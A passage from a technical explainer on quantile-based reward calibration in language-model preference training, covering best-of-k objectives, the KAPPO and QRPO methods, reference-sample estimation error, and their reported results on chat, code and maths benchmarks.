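In the first task, standard training settled on the lower peak, so the best-of-4 version did better even with a single response. That advantage came from escaping a local optimum and may not carry over to tasks without one. The second task shows the expected trade-off, as the best-of-4 version did worse than standard training with one response but better with four or more.

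For language models, the closest evidence comes from training Mistral-7B on maths problems for pass@n, the probability that at least one of n answers is correct. This is best-of-n with a perfect checker. The model solved 35.8% of problems within 32 attempts after standard training and 40.0% after training for pass@16, with standard errors of about two percentage points. None of these tests used a learned reward model, so they don't show how the weights behave when a response ranks first because of a scoring error.

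### An explicit formula for the best of k

InfAlign's optimal Φ must be found by iteration, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit formula for a closely related objective. The paper uses "sharpening" to mean training that concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. This raises the model's success rate on a single attempt but narrows the range of problems it can solve given many attempts.

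The general objective is max@k minus a KL penalty, where max@k is the average of the highest reward among k responses. With raw rewards, the optimal transformation differs from prompt to prompt and depends on the distribution of rewards under the optimal policy, which is unknown. Replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses solves this problem, because the quantiles of reference responses are uniformly distributed on every prompt. Max@k then becomes the probability that the best of the policy's k responses beats one reference response. InfAlign's best-of-n objective instead compares the best of n responses from each policy.

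As before, let F(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses with a quantile of at most u, and let f be its density.

1. A response helps only when it beats the policy's other k − 1 draws, so its marginal value rises with u at a rate of k·F(u)^(k−1).
2. The optimal density is proportional to the exponential of this value divided by β. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives f′/f = (k/β)·F^(k−1).
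3. Since F′ = f, the ratio f′/f is also the derivative of f with respect to F. Integrating gives f = C + F^k/β.

The constant C is the value at which F reaches exactly 1 at u = 1, which requires

∫₀¹ dv/(C + v^k/β) = 1.

The transformation is Φ(u) = β log(C + F(u)^k/β). It depends only on k and β, so a developer can compute a lookup table once and use it for every prompt. When k = 1, it reduces to the identity plus a constant.

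According to the formula, a larger k greatly reduces how strongly training suppresses the worst responses but hardly affects how strongly it favours the best. The optimal policy gives the worst responses C times as often as the reference policy does, and the best ones C + 1/β times as often. With β = 0.1, C is 0.0005 for k = 1, 0.20 for k = 2 and 0.51 for k = 4, while the multiplier for the best responses stays between 10.0 and 10.5.

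A larger k therefore hurts when only one response is sampled and helps only when there are several. Making bad responses rarer uses up KL divergence, which is worthwhile if every response counts. If selection will discard the bad ones, it is better to use that divergence to make excellent responses more common. The next table shows this for policies that all have a KL divergence of 0.636 nats. Each entry is the probability that the best of the policy's responses beats a single reference response.

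| Trained for | 1 response | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 80.4% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| k = 2 | 78.7% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| k = 4 | 74.6% | 96.9% | 99.6% |

The three methods share the factor F^(n−1), the probability that a response beats the policy's other draws. They differ in which opponent they use and in what they hold fixed during training.

| Method | What it maximises | What it ranks responses against | Fixed during training |
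|---|---|---|---|
| InfAlign | Win rate of the policy's best (or worst) of n over the reference policy's | Reference samples | Φ and the reference scores |
| Compute Aligned Training | Average reward of the best of n, approximately | The current batch | Only the weight formula |
| Win-rate max@k | Win rate of the policy's best of k over one reference response | Reference samples | Φ and the reference scores |

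### Testing larger k on code and maths

KAPPO, the training method from Matrenok and colleagues, changes only the reward or the KL coefficient, so training for the best of k doesn't require k new responses per prompt. They tested the win-rate version on programming with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The reward was the share of test cases passed, and each problem had 30 reference responses. They trained and validated on LeetCodeDataset, a collection of programming exercises, and ran the final test on the hard part of LiveCodeBench v6, which has newer and considerably more difficult problems.

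The experiments used k = 1, 2 and 4 and two algorithms: GRPO without a KL penalty, and A\*PO, which needs only one new response per prompt and fits the policy's log-probabilities to the reward by least squares. The results were similar for both. Training with k = 1 usually gave the largest improvement at a single attempt, but its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the untrained model eventually caught up. Training with k = 2 or 4 did slightly worse than k = 1 at one attempt but better with more attempts.

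This matches the theory, but the researchers report the scores only as curves, for one model and one benchmark. The comparison also doesn't hold KL divergence constant. At the same β, a larger k puts the optimal policy closer to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.30 nats for k = 1 and 0.40 for k = 4. Some of the advantage at large budgets could therefore come from staying closer to the reference policy, which would also preserve the variety of its answers.

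Ties are also a problem, because many programs pass the same share of tests and KAPPO counts a tie with a reference response as a full win. If all 30 reference programs fail every test, a new program that also fails every test gets a quantile of 1, the same as a program that passes them all. The transformed reward then can't favour the first success on the problems where a larger k should help most. With half credit for ties, the failing program would get 0.5 and the passing program would get 1.

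The version of KAPPO for pass/fail rewards avoids this. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1), where p\* is the optimal policy's success rate on that problem. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.92 if the optimal policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.004 if it succeeds 90% of the time, so training concentrates on hard problems. If no reference answer is correct, the first correct answer gets the full multiplier of k. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, this version with A\*PO performed about as well as PKPO, a dedicated algorithm that needs at least k new responses per prompt. On AIME 2026, a harder and more recent mathematics competition, training with k above 1 again overtook k = 1 as the number of attempts grew.

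## How do quantile rewards make offline training on single responses possible?

Generating and scoring new responses throughout training takes a lot of compute, so many developers train offline, on responses they collected in advance. The usual offline methods need two responses to each prompt, because comparing them cancels a constant that is very hard to calculate. With quantile rewards, the constant has a simple formula, so one scored response per prompt is enough. Matrenok and colleagues used this formula to develop quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO).

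### The constant that pairs cancel

For any reward R, the optimal policy is π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation for every response:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = R(x, y) − β log Z(x).

If a developer knew the right-hand side, she could train by ordinary regression, taking a response from any source and adjusting the policy until the left-hand side matched. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and it varies widely between prompts. In the earlier example with four responses per prompt and β = 1, Z is 1.29 on the first prompt and 5,544 on the second. A response scoring 5 on the second prompt is above average, yet the optimal policy gives it far less often than the reference policy does, because 5 is well below β log Z, which is 8.6. Without Z, the developer can't tell whether to make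 a response more or less likely.

Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes Z:

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) fits this difference by least squares. DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the result to recorded preferences.

As with BoNBoN's squared term, a pair fixes only the gap between two responses, so training can make both less likely. Matrenok and colleagues add that both responses may be better than what the model currently produces, so training may make a response worth learning from less likely.

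Other researchers keep the pairs and add information. Cal-DPO, in the form given in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), also pulls the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response towards 1/(2β) and that of the rejected one towards −1/(2β). This sets the level of each log-ratio, but every pair gets the same two targets, however good its responses are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses numerical ratings alongside the rankings.

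### Why sampling the constant fails

Z depends on the responses only through their scores. Grouping together all responses with the same score r turns the sum into an average over reference scores:

Z(x) = E[exp(r/β)].

This is the moment generating function of the reference scores, evaluated at 1/β. In principle, a developer could estimate it by scoring some reference responses and averaging the exponentials, but the highest scores dominate the average. On the second prompt above, the top response contributes 99.3% of Z. A sample containing only the other three responses, once each, would give an estimate of about 50 instead of 5,544.

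A long right tail makes the problem much worse. If reference scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimate of log Z from a large number n of samples has a standard deviation of about

√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n).

For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples per prompt, although e^100 is closer to 10^43. The scores that contribute most to Z lie around ten standard deviations above the mean, and only about one reference response in 10^23 scores that high.

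### The QRPO loss

Quantile rewards solve this by giving the reference scores a known distribution. They are uniform on [0, 1] when scores are continuous, so the average becomes an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

This is the same for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. Putting it into the regression gives the QRPO loss for one response:

(u(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

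In code, Matrenok and colleagues drop the −1 and replace β log Z with 1 + β log β, which avoids calculating the huge number e^(1/β).

Before training, the developer records each training response's score and its probability under the reference policy. The developer also scores a few responses sampled from the reference policy for each prompt. A training response's estimated quantile is the share of these reference responses that score no higher than it does. Training then needs no newly generated responses. The training responses can come from people, a stronger model or the reference policy itself, so the reference responses can also be used as training data.

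At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77. Training starts from the reference policy, so it raises the probability of responses above the 0.77 quantile and lowers the probability of those below it. The update shrinks to zero as a response's probability approaches its target, which the table gives as a multiple of the reference probability.

| Quantile of the response | Target at β = 0.1 | Target at β = 0.01 |
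|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 |

The break-even quantile rises to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. Matrenok and colleagues checked this on a preference dataset where the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely after an initial dip, and the rejected ones became less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. When β is small, a fall in the probability of good training responses, which puzzled users of DPO, therefore follows from the QRPO target.

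QRPO still has sampling noise because the quantile is an estimate. Matrenok and colleagues show that this noise is far smaller than that of a sampled Z at the same β, but the two rewards have very different optimal policies at that β. With normal scores, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the raw score is 50 nats from the reference, compared with 1.3 nats for the quantile reward. With a β large enough to bring the raw score's policy to 1.3 nats as well, 1,250 samples would estimate log Z to within about 0.1. Under QRPO, the same number of samples would leave an error of about 0.14 in the target log-ratio of a median response. So for normal scores, the quantile has no clear advantage in noise when both policies are equally far from the reference.

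A developer using raw scores would also need a different β for each prompt to keep the distance constant, and tails heavier than normal would make Z harder to sample. The logarithm of a small-sample estimate of Z is too low on average, so the targets for every response to a prompt tend to be too high. Errors in an estimated quantile have no such bias, so a squared loss can average them out.

### Other reward shapes, and rewards with few values

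The developer can apply a transformation Φ to the quantile and still calculate the constant, as

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(Φ(u)/β) du.

Z is β/(β + 1) for log u and 2β(β + (1 − β)e^(1/β)) for √u. If the integral has no formula, it can be computed numerically, once for each β. The inverse of the normal distribution function would restore a bell-shaped reward, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). However, that reward is hard to estimate even though Z is exact, because a response that outscores every reference sample has an estimated quantile of 1, which the function turns into an infinite reward.

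Matrenok and colleagues prove that the choice of Φ matters less as β falls. This holds for smooth, strictly increasing functions that are finite on [0, 1] and have a positive slope at u = 1, provided the developer scales β in proportion to that slope. In preliminary runs, log u did slightly worse than u. They suggest that such differences come from the optimisation path rather than the optimum.

The uniform formula fails when a reward has only a few possible values. For fewer than about ten values, Matrenok and colleagues count how often each occurs among the reference responses and sum over the values instead of integrating. In the earlier example of a test that the reference policy passes 30% of the time, the quantile is 0.7 for a failure and 1 for a pass, so at β = 0.1

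Z = 0.7 · e^7 + 0.3 · e^10 ≈ 7,376.

The target probability is 3.0 times the reference probability for a passing answer and 0.15 times for a failing one, which gives a pass rate of 90%. The uniform formula would set these multipliers to 10 and 0.5, and the probabilities would add up to 3.35 instead of 1.

Even with the correct Z, full credit for ties weakens training on hard problems when rewards are pass/fail, because the quantile gap between a pass and a failure equals the reference policy's pass rate. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a pass by 20 when that rate is 30% but by only 1.6 when it is 5%. With half credit for ties, the gap would be ½ at any pass rate. Matrenok and colleagues left experiments with pass/fail rewards to later work.

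### Results on chat

The chat experiments started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and used two datasets. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts with answers from a model stronger than either starting model, while UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts with answers of lower average quality from many models. The experiments compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length and drops the reference policy.

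Each method had the same tuning budget of three learning rates, three values of β and six ways of preparing the data. The data preparations covered the dataset's own responses or new ones from the model, with or without extra fine-tuning on preferred answers. The researchers selected models by their ArmoRM scores on validation prompts and then ran AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows win rates after AlpacaEval 2's statistical correction for length.

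| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO had the highest or joint-highest figure in all four columns, though its lead over SimPO was at most 2.8 points. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so their error bars cover only the randomness of evaluation, and small differences may not be reproducible.

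SimPO had the highest uncorrected ArmoRM scores on Llama and DPO had the highest on Mistral, in some cases by tiny margins. QRPO's advantage on Llama appears in the length-corrected scores and the independent benchmark, but not in the reward it was trained on.

### Results on programming

The programming task used about 2,600 LeetCode problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. The Llama model wrote 20 programs per problem. QRPO used all 20 both as training data and to estimate quantiles, while the other methods received them as ten random pairs. On the test problems, programs passed the following share of test cases on average:

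| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| SimPO | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 30.1% | 26.1% |
| DPO | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to its direct use of rewards, because converting rewards to preferences loses information. But QRPO and DPO were level on the validation problems, and each set contains only about 110 problems, so the lead over DPO could easily be chance. REBEL's results also count against the explanation, because it did worse than DPO despite keeping the size of the reward differences.

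Ties may have hurt QRPO's results here. The best run used β = 0.01, where the break-even quantile is just above 0.95, so with 20 samples the loss initially raises the probability of only those programs that no other sample beats. As with KAPPO, when all 20 programs fail every test, none beats another, so the loss makes all of them more likely.

### Length bias

Preference training often makes models wordier without making their answers better. The reward model ArmoRM was designed to counteract this, so Matrenok and colleagues tested whether a policy trained with it also avoids the problem. For each response, they compared its length, relative to reference responses to the same prompt, with its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely training has made that response.

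On Llama and Magpie-Air, longer responses had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO. SimPO produced shorter responses overall, but its trend was as strong as DPO's. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. The researchers conjecture that DPO and SimPO lose ArmoRM's resistance to length bias when they convert its scores into binary preferences.

The conversion to a binary signal can't be the whole explanation, because QRPO's reward on Magpie-Air was also binary. QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the reward was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise.

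QRPO's answers may still have been long, despite the absence of a trend. On Llama and UltraFeedback, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, the largest drop in the study. This suggests that long answers accounted for a good part of the uncorrected figure.

### Quantile or pointwise loss?

Quantile rewards make QRPO's exact pointwise loss possible, but the experiments don't show whether the rewards or the loss improved the results. REBEL is the closest comparison because it also uses a squared loss and ArmoRM scores. QRPO beat it in all four chat settings and on the programming test, but REBEL differs in both training on pairs and using raw scores. Training REBEL on quantile rewards would separate the two effects.

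Comparisons with two earlier pointwise methods, DRO and KTO, would also have been informative. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, which learns Z with a second network, because it is more complex and has no open implementation. They left out KTO, which drops Z and learns from binary labels, because it departs from the usual objective and had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests.

A precise quantile and the exact constant contributed little to the best Magpie-Air models. Both models were trained by comparing each response with one reference response, using β = 0.0003, where β log Z is 0.998. At the start of training, the loss pushes losing responses down about 400 times as hard as it pushes winning responses up. The target for a losing response is a log-ratio of about −3,300 nats, which a short run can't reach. The chosen checkpoints came after 160 of 764 steps for Llama and 320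 for Mistral, so early stopping probably determined how far these policies moved.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that such a small β relies on the model to generalise from worse responses to better ones, and that their models improved rapidly and later deteriorated sharply. For large training pipelines they recommend a larger β and several rounds, each using the latest policy as its reference. They show that N rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/N, but this assumes a fixed reward. If the developer also recalculates the quantiles against each new reference, the policy moves much further. Near the top of the scale, two rounds at β = 0.1 would then have the same effect as one round at about 0.009, compared with 0.05 for a fixed reward.

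### Another route, and use in practice

Li, Leng and colleagues (2026) address the normalisation problem differently in *Reward Alignment Optimization*. Their offline method also trains on single responses and uses a reward model to set exact target probabilities. It relies on what they call prefix consistency, which links the normalising constants of prompts that share a prefix. The definition of Z implies such a link, because a prompt followed by the opening words of a response is itself a prompt. Under the optimal policy, the probability of those opening words is their reference probability multiplied by Z for the longer prompt and divided by Z for the shorter one. Li and colleagues report that the method consistently outperforms existing direct alignment methods on several base models and prevents the probability of preferred responses from falling.

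*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open Swiss language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers used QRPO for preference alignment. They first used a reward model's scores, then had a language model judge responses against a set of stated values. Ten reference responses per prompt served both as training data and for estimating quantiles. QRPO came from a laboratory at EPFL, one of the institutions leading the Apertus project, so its adoption was not an independent endorsement. The next generation, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), used DPO for preference alignment instead.

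## How many reference samples does a per-prompt quantile need?

Calculating a response's exact calibrated reward would require comparing the response with everything the reference policy might write, so developers estimate it from K reference samples for the same prompt. Published experiments have used from 1 to 200 samples per prompt. The right number depends mostly on how finely training has to distinguish responses near the top of the scale.

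### The estimate and its error

Let z₁, …, z_K be the reference samples for a prompt. The estimated calibrated reward of a response y is the share of them that it beats:

û(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_i w(y, z_i),

where w is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Without ties, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution with K trials and success probability u. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and its standard error is √(u(1 − u)/K).

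| True quantile | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 30 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

The standard error shrinks as the quantile u approaches 1, but 1 − u, the share of reference responses that are better, shrinks faster. With 100 samples, the standard error at the 0.99 quantile is about as large as 1 − u itself. Estimating 1 − u with a standard error of half its value requires about 4u/(1 − u) samples, which is 36 at the 0.9 quantile and 396 at the 0.99 quantile.

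Balashankar and colleagues give a guarantee that covers every response to a prompt at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most

√(log(2/δ)/(2K)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the empirical distribution of K reference scores can be from the true one at any score. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.136. That is more than four times the standard error at the 0.9 quantile, so the guarantee is too loose to help much near the top. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 18,400 samples per prompt.

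Errors in the estimated quantiles of two responses to the same prompt are linked, because the developer compares both responses with the same reference samples. The estimates can tie, but they can't reverse the order of the two scores. A tie occurs when no reference score falls between them. For responses at the 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles, the probability of a tie is 0.95^K with K samples, or 44% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 100.

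### Where small errors become large ones

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 16, u¹⁵ is 0.21 at u = 0.9 and 0.46 at u = 0.95, so overestimating u by 0.05 more than doubles this factor. Errors of this size are common with 16 reference samples.

As a rough rule based on the standard error, the number of reference samples K should be several times n. A typical best-of-n winner has a quantile of about 1 − 1/n, where the relative error in its weight is roughly √(n/K). For n = 16, this error is about 40% with 100 samples and 100% with 16.

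When training on the plain calibrated reward, 1/β takes the place of n. An error of ε in the quantile multiplies a response's target odds by exp(ε/β), and most of the optimal policy's responses have quantiles within about β of 1. With 100 samples, a one-standard-error mistake changes the odds by a factor of 1.35 at the 0.9 quantile with β = 0.1, and by a factor of 2.7 at the 0.99 quantile with β = 0.01.

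Taking the logarithm also causes problems at low quantiles. A response at the 0.05 quantile scores below all 16 reference samples 44% of the time, which makes its estimated log-quantile minus infinity. Even when the estimate is above zero, its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more steeply to the left of any point than it rises to the right.

Functions that are steep near 1 have the opposite bias. Matrenok and colleagues calculated the exact errors for KAPPO's best-of-k transformation, using 30 reference samples, k = 4 and β = 0.1. At the median, the transformed reward has a standard deviation of 2.6% of its full range and is too high by 0.7% on average. At the 0.9 quantile, the standard deviation is 18.3% and the bias is 4.4%. The average is too high because the function curves upward, so an overestimated quantile raises the reward by more than an equal underestimate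 lowers it.

The slope of this transformation provably never exceeds k, so the standard deviation of the transformed reward is at most k times that of the quantile. In the worst case, the developer needs k² times as many samples for the same precision. When k = 1, the transformation is a straight line and the bias disappears.

### Saturation

Once a response beats every reference sample, its estimated calibrated reward is 1, and no better response can score higher. Without ties, this happens with probability u^K:

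| True quantile | K = 16 | K = 30 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

With 30 samples, a response at the 0.99 quantile usually gets the same reward as the best response the model could possibly write.

Saturation is rare at the start of training and becomes more common as the policy improves. If a policy is as good as best-of-n, its response beats all K reference samples with probability n/(n + K), which is the chance that the best of n + K reference draws is among the first n. With K = 30, the untrained policy saturates on 3% of its responses, a policy equivalent to best-of-16 on 35%, and one equivalent to best-of-64 on 68%. With K = 100, these shares are 1%, 14% and 39%.

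In policy-gradient training, saturated responses to a prompt get the same reward and differ only in their KL penalty. QRPO instead gives every saturated response the highest possible target, about 1/β times its reference probability, even if its true quantile is well below 1. Fresh draws from the reference policy that beat all 30 samples have an average true quantile of 31/32, or 0.97.

### Fresh noise and fixed distortion

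If the developer draws new reference samples every time she scores a response and trains on û itself, even one sample gives a correct gradient on average, because a single comparison is a win with probability u. However, the estimate is noisier with fewer samples. Averaged over reference responses, its variance is 1/(6K), while the calibrated reward itself has a variance of 1/12, so the noise variance is 2/K times the reward variance. That ratio is 2 with one sample, 0.125 with 16, and 0.02 with 100. Beyond a few dozen samples, the noise is small compared with the real differences between responses.

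Drawing fresh reference samples does not remove the bias caused by a nonlinear transformation of the estimated quantile û. If training uses log û or e^(10û), the average of the transformed estimates is still biased, no matter how many times the draw is repeated.

Most methods instead store one bank of reference scores per prompt and reuse it. Matrenok and colleagues point out that the error then becomes a fixed distortion of the reward. With 30 samples, the estimate for a response whose true quantile is 0.9 can easily be one standard error too high, at about 0.955. At β = 0.1, this raises the response's target odds by a factor of 1.7, and further epochs on the same prompt only fit the wrong target more closely. Errors on different prompts are independent, so they partly cancel if the model generalises from one prompt to another, but they have less chance to cancel when training runs for many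 epochs on a few prompts.

A finite bank also makes QRPO's normalising constant approximate. The formula Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) is exact for true quantiles, which are uniform, but estimated quantiles take only K + 1 values. With 30 samples and β = 0.1, the average of exp(û/β) over banks and reference responses is 14% higher than the formula gives. With one sample it is five times as high, so the target probabilities for a prompt would add up to about 5 instead of 1. KAPPO's regression similarly approximates its constant as 1, which is exact only for the true distribution of continuous scores.

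### Ways to reduce the error

**Smoothing** moves extreme estimates inwards. One natural choice is (wins + ½)/(K + 1), which is the same as adding the response itself to the bank and counting the tie as half a win. With 16 samples, the lowest possible estimate is 0.029, whose logarithm is −3.5, so the log reward stays finite. Smoothing also biases estimates towards ½, by about 0.016 at the 0.99 quantile with 30 samples. It adds no information, so two saturated responses remain tied.

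Capping an estimate can introduce a bias that more samples won't remove. KAPPO's version of DPO gives each prompt its own KL coefficient, which becomes infinite when the reference policy always succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues cap the coefficient at 2 and add half a failure to every bank, an adjustment whose effect disappears as the bank grows. On very easy prompts nearly every estimate hits the cap, so the estimates vary little but stay far below the exact coefficient.

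Larger banks reduce both noise and saturation, but the compute they need grows in proportion to K, while the standard error falls only as 1/√K. For continuous rewards, a developer could save samples by enlarging the bank only for prompts on which the policy often beats every reference sample. KAPPO uses 30 samples for every prompt, which the paper lists as a limitation.

A moving reference, such as BOND's anchor policy, keeps the policy's responses away from the top of the scale. But it requires new reference samples as the anchor moves, and the reward no longer measures the win rate over the original model.

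**Ranks within the training batch** need no separate reference bank if the algorithm already draws several responses per prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* estimates its best-of-n weights this way. The responses in a group can't all saturate at the top rank, because they are ranked against each other. However, a group of eight gives each response only seven opponents, so the standard error at the 0.9 quantile is 0.11. The ranks also compare each response with the current policy instead of a fixed one.

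A rolling buffer pools scores from recent batches. With 4,000 scores, the standard error at the 0.99 quantile would be only 0.0016. This works if one reward distribution applies to every sample, such as when they all answer the same prompt. Pooling across different prompts brings back the problem that calibration was meant to solve. In the earlier example, a buffer containing 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the first prompt and −5, 0, 5 and 10 from the second would rank the second-best answer to the second prompt above the best answer to the first. A buffer also contains scores from older versions of the policy, so it lags behind when the policy changes quickly.

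**A learned quantile model** shares information between prompts. Sessa and colleagues started a second language model from the reference policy and trained it to predict whether a given response would score at least as high as a random reference response. They used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no predictions. If the true probability is u and the model predicts q, the average loss is

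−u log q − (1 − u) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = u. One comparison per prompt is therefore enough to train the model, provided it sees many prompts, which is how it could match 16 samples per prompt on XSum.

Unlike a bank, the model may rank a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, because nothing in this loss forces its predictions to rise with the score. Sessa and colleagues suggest enforcing the order, using quantile regression, or assuming that scores follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. Assuming a distribution would also separate responses that beat every reference sample, but only as well as it describes the tail, where the developer has the least data.

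| Remedy | Bias | Variance | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing or a cap | Pulls extreme values inwards | Slightly lower | Almost none |
| Larger bank | None for û; falls as 1/K for smooth transformations | Falls as 1/K | More responses per prompt, once |
| Moving reference | Changes the objective | Same for a given K and quantile | New reference responses during training |
| Ranks within the batch | Changes the comparison policy | High in small groups | None if groups already exist |
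| Rolling buffer | Large if prompts differ | Very low | Storage |
| Learned quantile model | Depends on generalisation | Low if prompts are similar | A second model |

### Ties and pass/fail rewards

For a pass/fail reward, the only unknown is the reference policy's pass rate. With half credit for ties, the quantiles of a pass and a failure always differ by ½, so an error in the estimated pass rate shifts both equally. If the developer trains on the quantile directly, this error doesn't change the optimal policy. She would get the same policy by skipping the reference samples and using half the raw reward.

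With full credit for ties, the gap equals the estimated pass rate. If the bank contains no passes, the gap is zero and training can't favour a correct answer. A bank of 30 samples contains no passes 74% of the time when the true pass rate is 1%, and 4% of the time when it is 10%.

KAPPO's pass/fail version avoids the vanishing gap by scaling the raw reward, but the multiplier still depends on the estimated pass rate. For k = 4 and β = 0.1, a bank of 30 reference samples with no passes gives the maximum multiplier of 4. A single pass in the bank raises the predicted final success rate from 0 to 55% and lowers the multiplier to 0.36. If a prompt's true pass rate is 1%, the exact multiplier is 0.46, but most banks contain no passes, which makes the multiplier nearly nine times too large.

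The error shrinks quickly as prompts get easier. Matrenok and colleagues find that the predicted success rate has a standard deviation of 0.123 when the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and 0.026 when it passes half the time. At a pass rate of exactly zero there is no error, since no bank contains any passes. They also note that a larger bank can at first make the estimate for a very hard prompt more variable, because an occasional pass starts to appear. More samples help most on prompts where the bank is expected to contain few passes.

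In their maths experiments, they searched β values between 0.00025 and 0.001. The jump is much larger at these values. At β = 0.0005, one pass in the bank lowers the multiplier from 4 to about 0.003. So when the policy later finds a correct answer to a prompt with no passes in its bank, the initial push towards that answer is more than a thousand times as strong as on a prompt with one pass.

This doesn't seem to have hurt the results much. On the hardest MATH problems, KAPPO with A\*PO came within half a percentage point of PKPO, the algorithm that draws k new responses per prompt, whenever the number of attempts matched the k used in training. But every KAPPO run used 30 reference samples, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a larger bank would have done better or a smaller one just as well.

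Rewards with several levels, such as the share of test cases passed, fall between these cases. A bank can estimate the true distribution accurately even when scores tie, because the binomial calculation and the uniform guarantee don't require continuous scores. But with ties, the resulting quantiles aren't uniformly distributed, and adding samples doesn't change this.

### What the samples cost

A stored bank only has to be generated and scored once. KAPPO's bank for MATH held 30 responses to each of 7,500 prompts, or 225,000 in total. Generating it took about half an hour, which added 4% to 5% to a training run of 10 to 12 hours. The bank can be reused for every run with the same starting model and dataset, even if k, β or the learning rate changes. Over six runs, the added time averages about five minutes per run.

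Balashankar and colleagues' estimate for InfAlign, 29%, is much higher mostly because they counted forward passes instead of measuring time. A KAPPO run trains on 128,000 responses, each counted as three passes, so by the same method its calibration would take 225,000 of 609,000 passes, or 37%. Calibration's measured share of the time was far lower because generating a bank involves no gradients or weight updates, and a developer can run it in large batches on software built for fast inference.

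Whether KAPPO generates fewer responses than PKPO also depends on k. For k = 4, PKPO generates 512,000 responses during training, while KAPPO generates 353,000 including the bank. For k = 2, PKPO generates 256,000, so KAPPO generates fewer in total only if at least two runs share the bank.

Drawing 16 fresh reference samples at every visit to a prompt would require 1,280 samples per prompt over 80 epochs, compared with 100 for a stored bank of InfAlign's size. Sessa and colleagues describe generation as the main bottleneck in this kind of training, which is why J-BOND uses only two anchor samples per prompt.

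### Why one sample can be enough, and 100 too few

QRPO's best chat models on the Magpie-Air dataset used one reference response per prompt, while InfAlign used 100. The two methods needed different things from the estimate. InfAlign used exponential transformations that are steepest at one end of the scale, and it reused each prompt's reference responses for many epochs. QRPO trained on the quantile without a transformation, so a single comparison was correct on average, and errors could cancel over 98,000 prompts.

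The number of reference samples needed also depends on the source of the training data. A stronger model wrote the Magpie-Air responses, so many of them probably rank high among the reference policy's own. A response at the 0.95 quantile beats a random reference sample 95% of the time, so one sample is usually enough to identify it as good.

When the training responses come from the reference policy, their quantiles spread evenly over the scale, and the developer needs to tell them apart. With K separate reference samples, two such responses get different estimated quantiles with probability K/(K + 2). This is 33% for one sample, 60% for three, 91% for 20 and 98% for 100, so the first few samples help most. Matrenok and colleagues report that generating more reference responses improves QRPO's performance, and they present this as a way to use extra computation before training to get a better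 model.

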